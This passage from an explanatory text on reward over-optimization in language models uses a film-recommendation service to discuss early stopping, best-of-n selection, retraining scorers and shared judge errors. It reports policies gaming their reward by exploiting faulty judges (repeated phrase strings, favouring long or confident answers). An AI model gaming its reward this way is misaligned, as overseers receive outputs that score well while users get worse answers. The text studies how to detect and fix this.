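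A policy trained on rubrics offers one more signal, which Mahmoud and colleagues call the self-internalization gap. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers without it. The gap is

average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

The gap is normally negative and moves towards 0 as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without being prompted. In all four main runs, the gap had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's rubric score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, although there was no sign in the training reward that training should stop. Tracking the gap requires no outside judge, but it can't detect a bad rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge,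 the gap kept closing until the end of training, while the answers got worse according to the panel when it judged them without the rubric.

### Stopping early and repairing the reward

Based on the table, the service should probably keep the step-100 checkpoint. It recommends more films than the step-200 checkpoint, and the judge rates the two about equally. Before adopting the chosen version, the service should still have viewers compare it with B on fresh requests.

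Early stopping limits the harm but does not correct the proxy. In Gans's example, stopping at the ideal point gives an expected quality of 0.84, whereas training against a proxy that ranked the three outputs correctly would bring it close to 0.9. A stronger drift penalty does not correct the proxy either.

The service could also leave the policy unchanged, generate four recommendations for each request and show the viewer the one with the highest score. Gans argues for this approach when the objective may change, because developers can replace a faulty scorer without retraining the model. They can also use different scorers for casual viewers and enthusiasts, whereas a policy trained hard on one group's taste may no longer write what the other group wants. The service must generate four times as much text for every request, and selection can still over-optimize the score if the service raises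 the number of recommendations from four to 64.

The developers have to repair the reward before training further. A better judge helps, as the runs with GPT-OSS-120B showed. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for what an answer should avoid, or updating the rubrics during training, but tested neither. Specific repairs such as the check for repetition are quick, but the policy may learn to exploit another fault.

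A more general fix is to collect new human judgements on what the policy now writes. In Gans's example, 50 outputs from the starting model contain one string of phrases on average. After selection with *n* = 16, 50 outputs contain about 14, so viewers have many more chances to mark them down, and a scorer trained on their choices can learn to do the same. The service can retrain the scorer, resume training from an earlier checkpoint, and repeat the process with fresh labels each time the independent scores diverge again.

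Wang and colleagues' results with critique models partly support updating a scorer during training. Only some of their data had human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict the similarity reward for the rest. At every step, they updated this model on the policy's latest critiques before using its predictions. They report that this worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data. But the human critiques stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what experts would add by examining the new outputs. New feedback would also reflect the experts' blind spots. If viewers enjoy a confident tone and can't check the plot, each round of feedback will train the scorer to reward confidence more.

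### Errors that the judges share

An independent judge can reveal a fault only if it doesn't have the same fault. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel came from three companies and agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but the researchers do not rule out errors that the panel shares with the training judges. Their results give some reason for concern, since a weak judge and a strong one from the same developer failed in nearly the same proportions for each cause.

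Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose a model learns a trick that fools each of three judges 30% of the time. If the judges err independently, at least two of them will reject the trick in 78% of cases. If they are all fooled on the same texts, the majority will reject it in only 70% of cases, the same rate as a single judge. The panel's scores cannot reveal a trick that fools all three judges every time.

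That is roughly what happened in Li and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4 and a learned reward both favoured long answers and only human raters detected the decline. The film service should therefore reserve part of its budget for viewers to compare outputs from a few checkpoints without knowing which is which. Comparing 200 pairs at each of three checkpoints would take 600 judgements, enough to detect a large drop in quality but not a small one.
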